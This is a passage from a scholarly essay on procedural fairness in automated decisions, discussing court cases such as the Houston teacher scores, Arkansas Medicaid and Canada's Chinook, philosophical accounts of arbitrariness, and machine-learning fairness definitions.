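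Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's teaching that the district attributed to them. They did not receive the program or the statewide test scores that SAS used for comparison. The district admitted that teachers could not recalculate their own scores and that it did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce them, although he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could.

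Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district's FAQ explained that correcting one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which could change all the other teachers' reports. In a simplified example, three teachers' pupils gain 2, 5 and 8 points, an average of 5, so the teachers score −3, 0 and +3. A clerk then discovers that the third teacher's list contained the wrong pupils and that her true figure is 11. The average rises to 6 and the scores become −4, −1 and +5, so the first two teachers each lose a point because of an error in somebody else's file. With thousands of teachers, a single correction would usually have a tiny effect, but that could still change the outcome for a teacher whose index is −2.00.

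The judge, Stephen Smith, called this "house-of-cards fragility". Because every score depended on the others, a teacher needed the data behind all of them to be sure her own was right.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned how the laboratory worked in general and could cross-examine its director, but the appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples independently. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because laboratories detect cocaine by a settled method, while experts still argue about how to measure good teaching.

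The district argued that the Constitution did not oblige SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but he held that a public body that bases dismissals on a secret formula must give up that policy. The district also argued that a hearing officer could disregard the score. Smith did not believe an officer could freely do so, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low ratings. A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to use a secret risk score in sentencing on the ground that the score did not determine the sentence.

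### What the Houston ruling left open

The teachers also made a claim closer to arbitrary variation, that the scores were volatile and depended heavily on which model or test the district used. Smith rejected it because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between the method and a legitimate aim, and governments may use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores are correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers could therefore go to trial only over whether they could check their scores, not over whether the scores were a good basis for dismissal.

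Smith also defined accuracy narrowly, counting a score as accurate if SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. With full access, a teacher could have shown that a clerk had given her the wrong pupils, but showing that an equally good model put her in a higher group would not have helped her under this definition. Education Week (2017) reports that the approach put teachers of English learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores, which is a complaint about the method rather than the arithmetic.

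No trial ever decided how much access would have been enough. The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and settled in October 2017, agreeing not to use the method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

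### Arkansas: notice to the public

In Arkansas, home-care recipients stopped the use of an algorithm without having to reproduce any of its results. Nurses used to have discretion over how many hours of help a disabled or frail person received through Medicaid. In January 2016 the state's human services department introduced a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. A lawyer for the recipients said the formula cut care for most of them from about eight hours a day to five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

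Seven recipients sued in January 2017, and within two weeks a county judge barred the department from cutting their hours under the new system. The department appealed and lost. According to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the recipients estimated their average loss at 43% of their hours.

In the main ruling, in May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department's *Court Ordered Information* explains that the department's public consultation notice for the new programme had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change in assessment method.

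The same week, the department proposed an emergency rule that would have let it carry on without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018). The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding five to two because it thought the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department later put rules for awarding care through the ordinary process, and a panel of legislators backed them.

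This route has a big advantage over Houston's because one ruling protected every recipient in the state, including people who had never heard of the formula, without anyone having to prove an error in a particular case. But the protection lasts only until the agency consults properly, after which it may adopt the same formula. Public notice would also not help a recipient whose assessor ticked the wrong box. An agency would probably not think to consult the public on a change to how its software matches names or counts pay days, even if the change affected as many people as a new formula.

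### The one who decides must hear

Suppose the woman with two October pay days writes a five-page letter and explains the four-weekly cycle on page three. Software gives the officer a 100-word summary, from which he learns only that she disputes the income figure and is short of money. He considers this in good faith and rejects her objection. She had the chance to put her case, but the officer never saw her explanation of the pay cycle.

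The classic American authority on this is the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. In fifty lawsuits, the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or their arguments, and knew about the case only from his staff. An assistant had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order.

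The court held that the agents were entitled to prove this and that, if it was true, the order was invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the duty to weigh evidence falls on the person who makes the findings and "is not an impersonal obligation". He summarized the rule as "The one who decides must hear."

Hughes required the officer who made the decision to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it, but the Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take evidence, "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, and argument could be in writing.

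An agency can therefore say that summarising software does the job of a subordinate. The comparison is fair if the agency knows how often the software leaves out something important, and if the officer can and does open the original. It is weaker where nobody has measured the omissions. The Home Office checked for omissions in its asylum pilot and still requires officials to read all the evidence. An officer who reads only the summary for lack of time is in much the same position as the Secretary in the agents' account.

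When the stockyards case returned in 1938, the Secretary described what he had done. He had dipped into about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, taken the agents' written arguments home to read, and talked to officials. He had then signed 180 findings drafted by the department that had argued the case against the agents, changing only some of the rates. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and said that judges should not probe his mental processes. It still struck the order down, because the agents had not seen the proposed findings and so had no chance to answer them.

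This second ruling may be more useful to a claimant today than the first. She will rarely be able to prove what an officer considered, and Citron notes that in a later round of the same litigation, in 1941, the court presumed officials to be people of conscience. But software can record what it displayed, and a court can compare that record with her letter without asking what the officer thought. If the agency sent her the summary before the officer decided, she could also point out that page three was missing.

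Both *Morgan* cases depended on a statute that required a "full hearing", and the court compared the Secretary's duty to that of a judge. An agency that decides thousands of small claims a day may owe claimants much less.

### The Chinook cases

The main authority for the opposite view, that a human officer's final decision is enough, is Canadian case law. Canada's immigration department has used a program called Chinook since 2018 to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It runs on Excel, according to Otchengco, a law student who wrote about the cases, and it sets out information from applications for officers to work through.

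In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found that an officer had made it. In passages quoted by the immigration lawyers' association CILA, he held that the use of artificial intelligence was "irrelevant" for that reason, and because a court on judicial review examines whether the decision was fair and reasonable, whatever tools the officer used. To do otherwise, he said, would "elevate process over substance".

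The headline of BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* overstates the ruling, since the judge did not find that a computer had written anything on its own. But courts have followed the ruling. A Law360 Canada survey calls it the leading authority and finds that judges continue to accept software-assisted processing where an officer remains responsible for the result.

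Some of the challenges would have failed anyway. In one, the Federal Court of Canada found nothing unfair in the use of Chinook to refuse an Indian worker whom the officer did not expect to return home. The officer had found too little evidence of family ties in India, but the applicant had sent none, so the change of format could not have caused any to be lost.

*Haghshenas* is a good answer to someone who objects to software as such, but not to an applicant who sent in a bank statement that the officer never saw. An officer did decide that application, but on a different file from the one the applicant submitted. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* argues that officers must still consider the whole application, and that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gave them a truncated view of it.

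The fullest argument on this came in *Mehrara* (2024), about a refused study permit and a related visa. The applicants told the Federal Court of Canada that the official record was incomplete because the department does not keep some of the information that Chinook produces. They argued that the court could not review the decision without the documents the officer had seen.

Justice Battista disagreed. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he held that the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet were not relevant to the review the applicants had requested. Notes are evidence of what an officer was thinking, which has little or no bearing on whether the reasons are sound. He still set the refusal aside because the reasons did not match the applicants' evidence.

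The result shows the strength of the Canadian approach, which is that applicants can win without finding out what the software did, as long as it lost something important enough that a reader of the refusal would notice its absence. The woman with the four-weekly wages might well succeed if the officer's reasons never mentioned her pay cycle. The approach works badly when the lost material was one consideration among several, or when the reasons are short and would fit almost any file. Then only a record of what the officer saw could reveal the omission, and under *Mehrara* the department may not have to produce one.

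Lawyers still disagree about how long this position can last. Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions* treats as unresolved whether the right to reasons in *Baker* includes a right to have a human write them or reach the decision. Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argues that risk flags, summaries and refusal templates influence an officer's reasoning even when the officer signs the decision, so the department should not treat them as mere office equipment.

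### Reasons that leave out what decided the case

A customer complains that his bank charged him a fee twice, and the bank's language model refuses him a payment. The refusal letter says he gave too little evidence of a loss. A member of staff later pastes in the same complaint and evidence, formatted as a numbered list, and the model awards a payment.

The evidence was identical in both versions, so it cannot explain why he lost with one and would have won with the other. The bank may still defend the letter as a justification, since a careful person could have thought the evidence thin. But as an account of what decided his case, the letter is incomplete at best, and misleading if he takes it to mean that he needed better evidence. He may spend weeks looking for old statements when a different layout would have been enough.

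Whether this breaches a duty to give reasons depends on what the reasons are for. If they are meant to show a judge whether the result is justifiable, which is roughly how Justice Battista treated them, the bank's letter might be adequate. Appeal judges could uphold either a refusal or a payment on the same facts, just as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in opposite answers from the same model. But reasons are also meant to let people learn what counted against them so that they can respond, which was Lord Mustill's concern in *Doody*. A justification that played little part in the result is almost useless for that purpose.

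Some reasons given for decisions are false. Robodebt's demands treated people as having under-reported their income when the agency's averaging had created the discrepancy. The Houston teachers alleged a less obvious problem, that supervisors had to align their ratings of a teacher's classroom work with her test-based score. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith found a genuine dispute about it. If the teachers were right, a teacher who believed that two separate assessments had gone against her had actually been judged on one assessment counted twice.

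An agency cannot list every formatting choice in every letter, and few people would read such a list. It could reasonably mention a choice if a different one would have changed the result, for example "we counted wages paid between 1 and 31 October; over three months your income was below the limit". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result. The agency's letter would extend this to how the data were prepared. To write it, the agency has to run the case again by another method.

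### Reproducing a decision in order to contest it

*Banks* and the Houston ruling both treat the ability to repeat a result as part of a fair hearing. A person who can't repeat it has to take the agency's word that nobody made a mistake. For an automated decision, the agency would have to keep three things:

- the documents the person sent, or the records it collected about her;
- the input that the software read after preparation;
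- the versions and settings of the software, including those that prepared the input.

An expert can check the calculation using the prepared input and the settings, but she also needs the original documents to check how the input was prepared. If an agency stores only the prepared input, it can prove that its software worked correctly without anyone noticing that a payslip was left out.

Checking an automated decision sometimes requires other people's information. To check her score, a Houston teacher would have needed the test scores of many children she had never taught, which a school district could hardly disclose. An independent expert bound to secrecy could do the check instead, or a regulator or court could, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

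Language models make it harder to repeat a decision exactly, because a rented model may answer the same text differently on a second run. A different answer shows that the file alone did not determine the outcome, though it does not prove that the first answer was miscalculated. If a claimant's expert ran her prepared file 100 times and the model granted the claim in 45 of those runs, the claimant would have strong evidence that chance affected the result, but a court might still ask whether a reasonable officer could have refused the claim.

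A result can also be reproducible but arbitrary. The program that adds up October's wages will produce the same total every time. By repeating the calculation, the claimant can find out which month was chosen, but she then has to persuade somebody that another period would have been better.

### Citron's proposals and what has come of them

Citron wrote when most automated systems applied coded rules, and she wanted agencies to build procedural protection into the software and its testing. She thought hearings alone would not be enough, because officers tend to trust a computer's answer. This tendency, known as automation bias, does not disqualify an officer the way a financial interest would.

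Governments have taken up several of her proposals, though seldom in the form she suggested.

| Citron's proposal | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|
| Record the facts and rules behind every step of a decision | Australia had embraced this before she wrote; the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs |
| Train hearing officers to expect errors from computers | The AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can stay alert to over-reliance |
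| Make officers explain in detail how far they relied on the software | Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role, but not of the officer's thinking |
| Test systems on cases designed by independent experts, before launch and after every change of policy | Canada's directive requires testing before launch; the Idaho court ordered regular testing of the Medicaid formula |
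| Publish the source code | Canada's directive tells departments to release code that the government owns, with exceptions |
| Let the public comment on design and testing | The Arkansas ruling enforced public notice of a new method, but not a say in the design |

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules also delays its duties on logs and oversight. Canada's directive requires departments that license a company's software to keep the right to inspect and test it, a right Houston did not have.

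She proposed that American courts change how they apply the *Mathews* test. Judges tend to assume that the cost of an extra safeguard will recur in every case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), for instance, the Supreme Court refused full hearings to suspended pupils largely because schools would have had to hold one for every short suspension.

Citron points out that software is different, because an expert who finds a fault has found it for everyone it affects. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to work out why a program stopped a claimant's $4,000 benefit. The fee is hard to justify for her case alone. But if the same fault cost 300 people $4,000 each, correcting it is worth $1.2 million, and the benefits of 13 of them would cover the fee.

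The argument is sound for faults in code and for defaults that apply to everyone, such as an averaging period. It is weaker for a caseworker's typing error or a letter that a language model happened to read unfavourably, because correcting either does little for the next claimant. Judge Smith did not need the argument in Houston, because *Banks* already gave the teachers a right to test the evidence against them.

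Publishing the source code has a similar limit. It would have shown Colorado's applicants which rule the programmers had written, but it would not have shown a Houston teacher which pupils were on another teacher's list, or the woman with the five-page letter what the officer had read.

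## When arbitrary variation makes a procedure unfair

An agency could send the woman with two October pay days a full notice, hear her out and give honest reasons, and she would still lose her benefit because it counted one month's income instead of three. A short philosophical argument suggests that this is unfair to her:

1. A fair process treats like cases alike.
2. Two equally defensible preparations of one file describe the same case.
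3. So a process that decides the two preparations differently fails to treat like cases alike.
4. So that process is unfair.

### Testing the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* connects the demand to treat like cases alike with the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century summary of Roman law that defined justice as a constant will to give each person their due. On this account, constancy means applying stable rules impartially, and justice is the opposite of arbitrariness.

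The legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out in 1982 that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A nurse and a plumber with identical payslips are alike for an income test but not for a hospital that needs nurses. In a benefit case the legislation sets the purpose, and whether a claimant's letter uses a numbered list is irrelevant to any plausible purpose. Pay dates are harder to judge, because they can matter to a benefit meant to relieve immediate hardship.

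Two preparations that differ only in layout nearly always describe the same case, because the facts are identical. A one-month and a three-month income figure report different facts about the same woman, and both are correct. The agency could say that it asked whether she was poor in October, while she wants it to ask whether she was poor that autumn. But unless the law specifies the month, both figures are ways of answering the same legal question, so the two preparations still describe the same case.

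The claim is false when a preparation leaves out something relevant, as when a summary omits page three of a letter. The person then has a different and usually stronger complaint, that the officer never considered her case.

The step to unequal treatment also has a gap. The agency decided the woman's file only once, so she is comparing the actual decision with a hypothetical one. Philosophers call a claim of justice comparative if it depends on what other people have or can claim. If the agency counts one month for everybody, she has no actual like case to point to, just as she has no comparator in English law. Such cases do arise when a bank uses a language model to decide complaints. Among thousands of customers, some will describe the same double charge in a list and others in a paragraph, and a few will get different answers for that reason.

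The argument is therefore strongest when preparation varies from file to file. If the agency uses one method for everyone, the argument shows only that the choice of method determines who gets paid and that the agency needs a reason for its choice.

The woman may also have a non-comparative claim, which is that she should get the benefit if she meets the conditions, whatever anybody else receives. The two kinds of claim can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several equally deserving candidates for a smaller number of academic honours. Honouring some of them is unfair to the rest, but honouring nobody gives every candidate less than they deserve. Similarly, an agency that made its decisions consistent by refusing every doubtful claim would deny the benefit to some people who meet the conditions.

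### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

How much an unstable decision matters depends partly on whether there was a right answer to find. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, separates three situations:

- In perfect procedural justice, people have an independent standard for a just result and a procedure that is certain to reach it. If equal slices of cake are just, the person who cuts the cake should take the last slice.
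- In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a careful trial can go wrong.
- In pure procedural justice, as in a fair lottery, the process alone makes the result fair. Any division of money is fair if it results from fair bets that everyone entered freely.

Real decisions do not fit these types exactly.

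| Decision | Is there a right answer apart from the procedure? | Closest type | If another preparation changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit with a fully specified income rule | Yes | Imperfect, or nearly perfect if the records are right | At least one result is wrong |
| Benefit where the law says only "income" | In clear cases | Imperfect in clear cases, close to pure in borderline ones | In borderline cases, neither result need be wrong |
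| Criminal risk score that labels people high or low risk | Yes, whether the person reoffends, but nobody knows it in time | Imperfect | At least one label is wrong |
| Lottery for a council flat | No, if the applicants have equal claims | Pure | Something interfered with the draw |

Where there is a right answer, the flip rate reveals something about accuracy. Suppose an agency prepares every file in two ways and makes yes-or-no decisions. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of decisions that are wrong under each method, $p$ the flip rate, and $b$ the share of cases that both methods get wrong. When the two decisions differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so

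$$e_1 + e_2 = p + 2b.$$

If the two methods reach different decisions for 15% of people, their error rates add up to at least 15%, so at least one method is wrong about 7.5% of people or more. The agency can work this out without knowing the right decision for anyone.

Risk scores are the most awkward of these examples. If one model gives a man a 40% chance of reoffending and another gives him 60%, his later behaviour can't show which figure was right for him. If a court keeps him in prison because of the higher score, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. The legal scholar Morss argues against Rawls that even a criminal trial is best understood as pure procedural justice. If so, a verdict's fairness depends entirely on the procedure behind it, and an accident in preparing the evidence would matter even when the verdict matches the facts.

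In Rawls's account of pure procedural justice, a result is fair only if people actually carried out the fair procedure. A gambler cannot take someone's money and defend the result by pointing out that fair bets could have produced it. Similarly, an agency that refuses a borderline benefit claim because of how its software laid out the file cannot justify the refusal by saying that a careful officer might have refused it too. Yet courts often accept something close to this defence when they ask only whether the result was within the range of reasonable decisions.

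### One arbitrary decision, or the same one everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that when employers and lenders are free to set their own criteria, an isolated arbitrary decision is not in itself a wrong. Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman who would have repaid, and a better program would have accepted her. The lender loses some profit, but it had no duty to her to pursue profit efficiently. They respond similarly to the argument that like cases should be treated alike. If a tool for choosing factory workers accepts one of two equally skilled applicants and rejects the other, the tool could be better, but that alone does not wrong the rejected applicant.

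A lender can wrong applicants by refusing them because of their race, or by announcing criteria, letting people rely on them and then using different ones. Creel and Hellman think the wrong in these cases is the discrimination or the broken promise, not the arbitrariness.

They think the moral problem arises when one rule, or several rules trained on the same data, shuts the same person out of most jobs or loans. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the number of people every system fails by the number expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their refusals are unrelated, 0.8% of applicants are refused by all three. If they share one rule, the figure is 20%, or 25 times as many. According to the article, some blanket rejections are still justified, such as those of would-be lawyers who have not passed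 the bar exam.

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose keeping a set of equally good models and picking one at random for each decision. For example, one hiring model might wrongly reject Juan and an equally accurate one might wrongly reject Alice. If five employers all use the first model, none of them will interview Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random, he has a 97% chance of passing at least one screening, and so does Alice.

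Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. Using different algorithms only changes who misses out. In their example, two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C is left without a job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and C misses out in 12. If all the rankings are equally likely, C's chance of missing out is one in three either way.

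They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent one would take new qualifications and recent work into account. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every result depends on a single ranking.

Their argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of places. They accept that if each firm hired everyone above a set score, variety between firms would help more people, but they point out that this assumes more jobs. That is a good answer for jobs, but a lender can often lend to everyone who passes its test, and a benefit agency is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, so a shared arbitrary rule can increase the number of people who go without loans or benefits.

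Creel and Hellman's claim about isolated decisions does not transfer easily to public agencies either. They limit it to fields where no specific criteria guide the decision, and they acknowledge that a person may have other rights that make arbitrariness matter. A benefit agency applies criteria set by legislators, and people who meet those criteria have a right to the money. Unlike the lender, the agency has a duty to the people it assesses to pursue the scheme's purpose competently.

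The state also has no competitors. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains the American requirement that government decisions have a rational basis partly by pointing to this monopoly, since a person whom the state refuses cannot apply elsewhere. A single default in one agency's software can therefore have the reach that Creel and Hellman fear from an algorithm that dominates a market.

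The chapter is also stricter about private firms than Creel and Hellman are. It holds that an employer who decides important matters by coin toss fails to respect applicants, even if they can apply elsewhere. On that view, a bank that refuses someone because of the layout of her letter wrongs her a little, even if ten other banks would accept her. On Creel and Hellman's view, she has had bad luck, unless the bank told applicants that it would judge them only on their finances. The disagreement is about whether a firm owes applicants reasons at all, which statistics about flip rates cannot settle.

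### When chance is fair

Chance is sometimes the fairest way to decide. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) notes that lotteries already help allocate places at public schools and medical schools, and that hospitals have used them for COVID-19 treatments. It argues that allocation by machine learning should also include randomness.

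Broome goes further, arguing that people with slightly unequal claims should get chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, because fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, choosing someone with certainty can come closer to the ideal chances than choosing at random. Suppose two candidates' claims justify chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the job to the stronger candidate misses each figure by 10 points, while tossing a coin misses each by 40.

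Chance can be a fair way to decide close cases, but a fair lottery has to meet several conditions, and an undisclosed accident of formatting fails nearly all of them. An agency would therefore have a weak defense if it called such an accident a lottery, even if the case may have been close because two sensible ways of laying out the file led to opposite answers.

A lottery is a response to scarcity. A housing authority with ten flats and a hundred equally needy families has to turn ninety away somehow. Most benefits are not scarce in this sense, since paying one eligible person does not stop the agency from paying the next. Whether a claimant gets the money should therefore depend only on whether she qualifies.

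For a random draw to be fair, the people in it must also have roughly equal claims. A case whose outcome flips is borderline for the model, but it may not be borderline on the merits. For example, a language model may treat a strong complaint as borderline because the customer wrote it in an unusual order.

Everyone also needs the same odds. A lottery organiser can guarantee this, but nobody controls the odds when the outcome depends on formatting. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports recent findings that the arbitrariness of model choice affects some demographic groups more than others. The same could happen with formatting if, for instance, people who fill in forms on a phone produce files that the software reads less well.

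People must know when chance affects a decision, and this was part of the problem in *Holmes*, the New York housing case. A family that loses a lottery knows it was unlucky and can enter the next one, but the bank customer whose refusal letter mentioned thin evidence had no way to know that chance had played a part.

Finally, a lottery needs someone to run it, but nobody decided that layout should settle borderline cases or checked that it does so evenly. If the software always lays out a certain kind of file badly, an applicant with that kind of file will lose each time she applies, whereas a new lottery would give her a new chance.

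An agency could meet these conditions by announcing a draw and holding it only between people with equal claims to something scarce. It would probably face the public dislike of random choice that Meyer and colleagues found. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue that having many equally good models to choose from may not lead to the fairer decisions researchers have hoped for. For instance, a random choice among models does not help a qualified person whom all the models reject.

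### Human officials vary more

Defenders of automated decisions often reply that human officials are much less consistent, and evidence from American asylum cases supports them. In 2007, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. If both judges had heard the same applicants and granted asylum at these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100.

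Because judges may not receive the same mix of cases, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2016 how the same typical applicant would fare before different judges. For people who claimed asylum as a defence against deportation, the chance of success varied by 57 percentage points. Both studies used decisions made before 2015, so today's gaps may be larger or smaller. But the measured gaps are so large that a program whose answer changes with the wording in 4% to 6% of pairs, as in Priest's study of complaints, seems consistent by comparison.

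This is a strong argument for considering software, but a weak one for tolerating variation that the agency could remove. Suppose an agency replaces officers who disagreed about 30 cases in 100 with a program whose decisions change with the layout of the file in 5. The agency now treats people more consistently overall, but those 5 people can still object that layout decided their claims. The fact that inconsistency used to affect more people does not answer their objection. The agency also has a better chance of fixing the problem, because it can run the same file through a program many times, while an officer cannot forget a file and read it afresh.

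Another common reply is that human variation at least reflects judgment. Two judges may differ because one thinks a certain kind of threat amounts to persecution and the other does not. An applicant can argue with that view and an appeal court can correct it, whereas an applicant cannot argue with the effect of a line break on an automated decision. This is true of some human variation, but probably not of most of it. Few judges would write in their reasons that they are sceptical of asylum seekers generally, and officials do not record that they were tired or irritable.

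Software can also make people more consistent without replacing them. *(De)Noise* (2024) describes an experiment in which people estimated house prices and then reviewed their estimates. Some received a program's advice, while others compared pairs of their own estimates that an algorithm had picked. Both methods made the estimates more accurate and brought different people's answers closer together. Nothing the researchers tried worked without some data.

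But if officials all follow the same advice, they also share its arbitrary features. The effect on decisions depends on how much a score influences the person who reads it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that the debate about arbitrary models has largely lacked evidence on this. It describes an experiment in selective college admissions that shows each reviewer the score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, and measures whether a more favourable score changes the outcome. The models' disagreement does not affect applicants if reviewers ignore it, but if reviewers follow the score, having a human sign the decision does not protect applicants.

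### Consistency without justification

The easiest way to stop decisions from changing with how a file is prepared is to prepare every file the same way. The woman's agency already does this by counting a calendar month for everybody. That makes its decisions consistent, but consistency does not justify them, just as it does not justify the choices of the coach who picks runners by shoe colour.

Some arbitrary rules are harmless once everyone follows them. For example, nobody is worse off if a country drives on the left rather than the right. But any period for counting income suits some people's pay dates better than others', and if the agency never changes the period, the same people keep losing, as Sharon Pantellerisco did in eleven months out of twelve.

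Making an arbitrary choice permanent can make it more unfair to some people. If layout varies by accident, a customer who loses this year may win next year. If the bank standardises on the layout that happens to work against him, he will keep losing. The bank's flip rate will be zero, but the bank will have no good answer if he asks why it chose that layout.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) concludes that deliberate variety is desirable when arbitrary individual decisions are less worrying than everyone making the same decision. That describes hiring fairly well, because there are many employers, rejected applicants can try elsewhere, and nobody has a complete account of what makes a good employee. Medicine is a counterexample. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that disagreement between models can help avoid systemic exclusion, but regard it as a serious risk to patients, whose treatment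 may depend on which model the hospital happened to install.

Public benefits are more like medicine than hiring. Using different methods within one agency does not give a claimant a second chance, because she gets one decision. She also needs to be able to predict that decision when she considers taking on extra shifts. So the agency should use one method consistently and be able to defend it.

A sufficient defence would usually connect the method with the purpose of the scheme. For example, a claimant can examine and dispute the reason "We count one month because the benefit pays for this month's rent", but not "The software came with that setting". Cost can also be a reason, since an agency may not be able to afford to collect three months of payslips from everybody, but it has to be the actual cost, not a guess made after someone complains.

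Sometimes an agency has no reason to prefer one method over another, such as when two assessment periods serve the purpose equally well and cost the same. It still has to choose, and choosing is not unfair in itself. The choice becomes unfair if the agency conceals it, applies it to only some people, or keeps it after learning that the losses repeatedly fall on the same group. It is also hard to justify enforcing the choice against someone who would qualify under every other sensible method, because the agency has no reason to think its own method is better.

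### Definitions from machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried to define procedural fairness in ways they can measure. Their definitions are useful for finding discrimination, but they mostly start from the finished input, after the steps that caused the woman's problem.

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending, uses to help judges decide on bail. Most respondents thought it unfair to use five of the ten.

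The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgments. In a pilot survey, 74% of answers cited relevance, and more than 40% mentioned whether the information can be assessed reliably. From a person's ratings of a fact on the eight properties, the researchers could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether she would think it fair to use. Concerns about discrimination contributed surprisingly little to the predictions.

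In related work from 2018, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined a model's procedural fairness as the share of people who consider all of its input features fair to use. A system that counts one month of income and a system that counts three would get the same score, because the definition treats income as one feature. Respondents' judgments of reliability come closest to the problem of inconsistent inputs, but they concerned whether an answer about, say, criminal attitudes could be reliable in general, not how a particular office records it.

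Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that this definition ignores what the model does with its inputs. When they trained a small neural network on COMPAS data that included race, its decision process showed no clear bias towards either racial group. They define procedural fairness by the model's reasoning instead. Two people with similar records should go through a similar decision process. In symbols, if $d_x$ measures how different two records are, and $d_\Phi$ how different the model's reasoning about them is, then

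$$d_\Phi(\Phi(x_i), \Phi(x_j)) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_x(x_i, x_j) \approx 0.$$

They represent the model's reasoning with a standard technique that estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. To compare men and women, for example, they find 100 pairs of a man and a woman with similar records and test statistically whether the two sets of estimates differ. A model passes if the test finds no significant difference. The test correctly separated the fair and unfair models that they had built for nine datasets. On Dutch census data, a model passed with a perfect score of 1.000 although its rate of favourable predictions differed by 14 percentage points between men and women, so a process that is fair in this sense can still produce unequal results. Because the test uses only 100 pairs, it could also easily miss a difference that affects a few people.

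Because the definition applies only to similar records, it can miss inconsistencies in how inputs are prepared. If the woman's October income is £1,500 and her three-month average is £1,000, the two versions of her file are not similar, so the definition does not require the model to reason about them in the same way. Wang and colleagues also prepared every dataset in one fixed way, including replacing categories with numbers. If an office codes "married" as 0, "single" as 1 and "divorced" as 2, it arbitrarily makes single people closer to divorced people than married people are. A different numbering could change which people count as similar.

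Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, look further back, at the process that produced the data. They diagram its causal links, such as the effect of sex on education and of education on income, and mark the ones they consider objectionable. A common approach is to adjust the model until the objectionable links have no effect on the prediction. They show that this can also distort the legitimate links, and that several adjustments may be equally good, with no reason to prefer one. They call the result "disguised procedural unfairness". Their method removes the objectionable influences and leaves the rest alone.

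Of the three definitions, this one comes closest to addressing arbitrary variation, because it adopts Rawls's requirement that arbitrary contingencies should not affect people's opportunities. But the diagram can include only the causes that somebody thought to draw. If "monthly income" appears as a single item, the diagram omits the choice of month. A researcher could add that choice as a separate cause, and the method might then treat it as objectionable.

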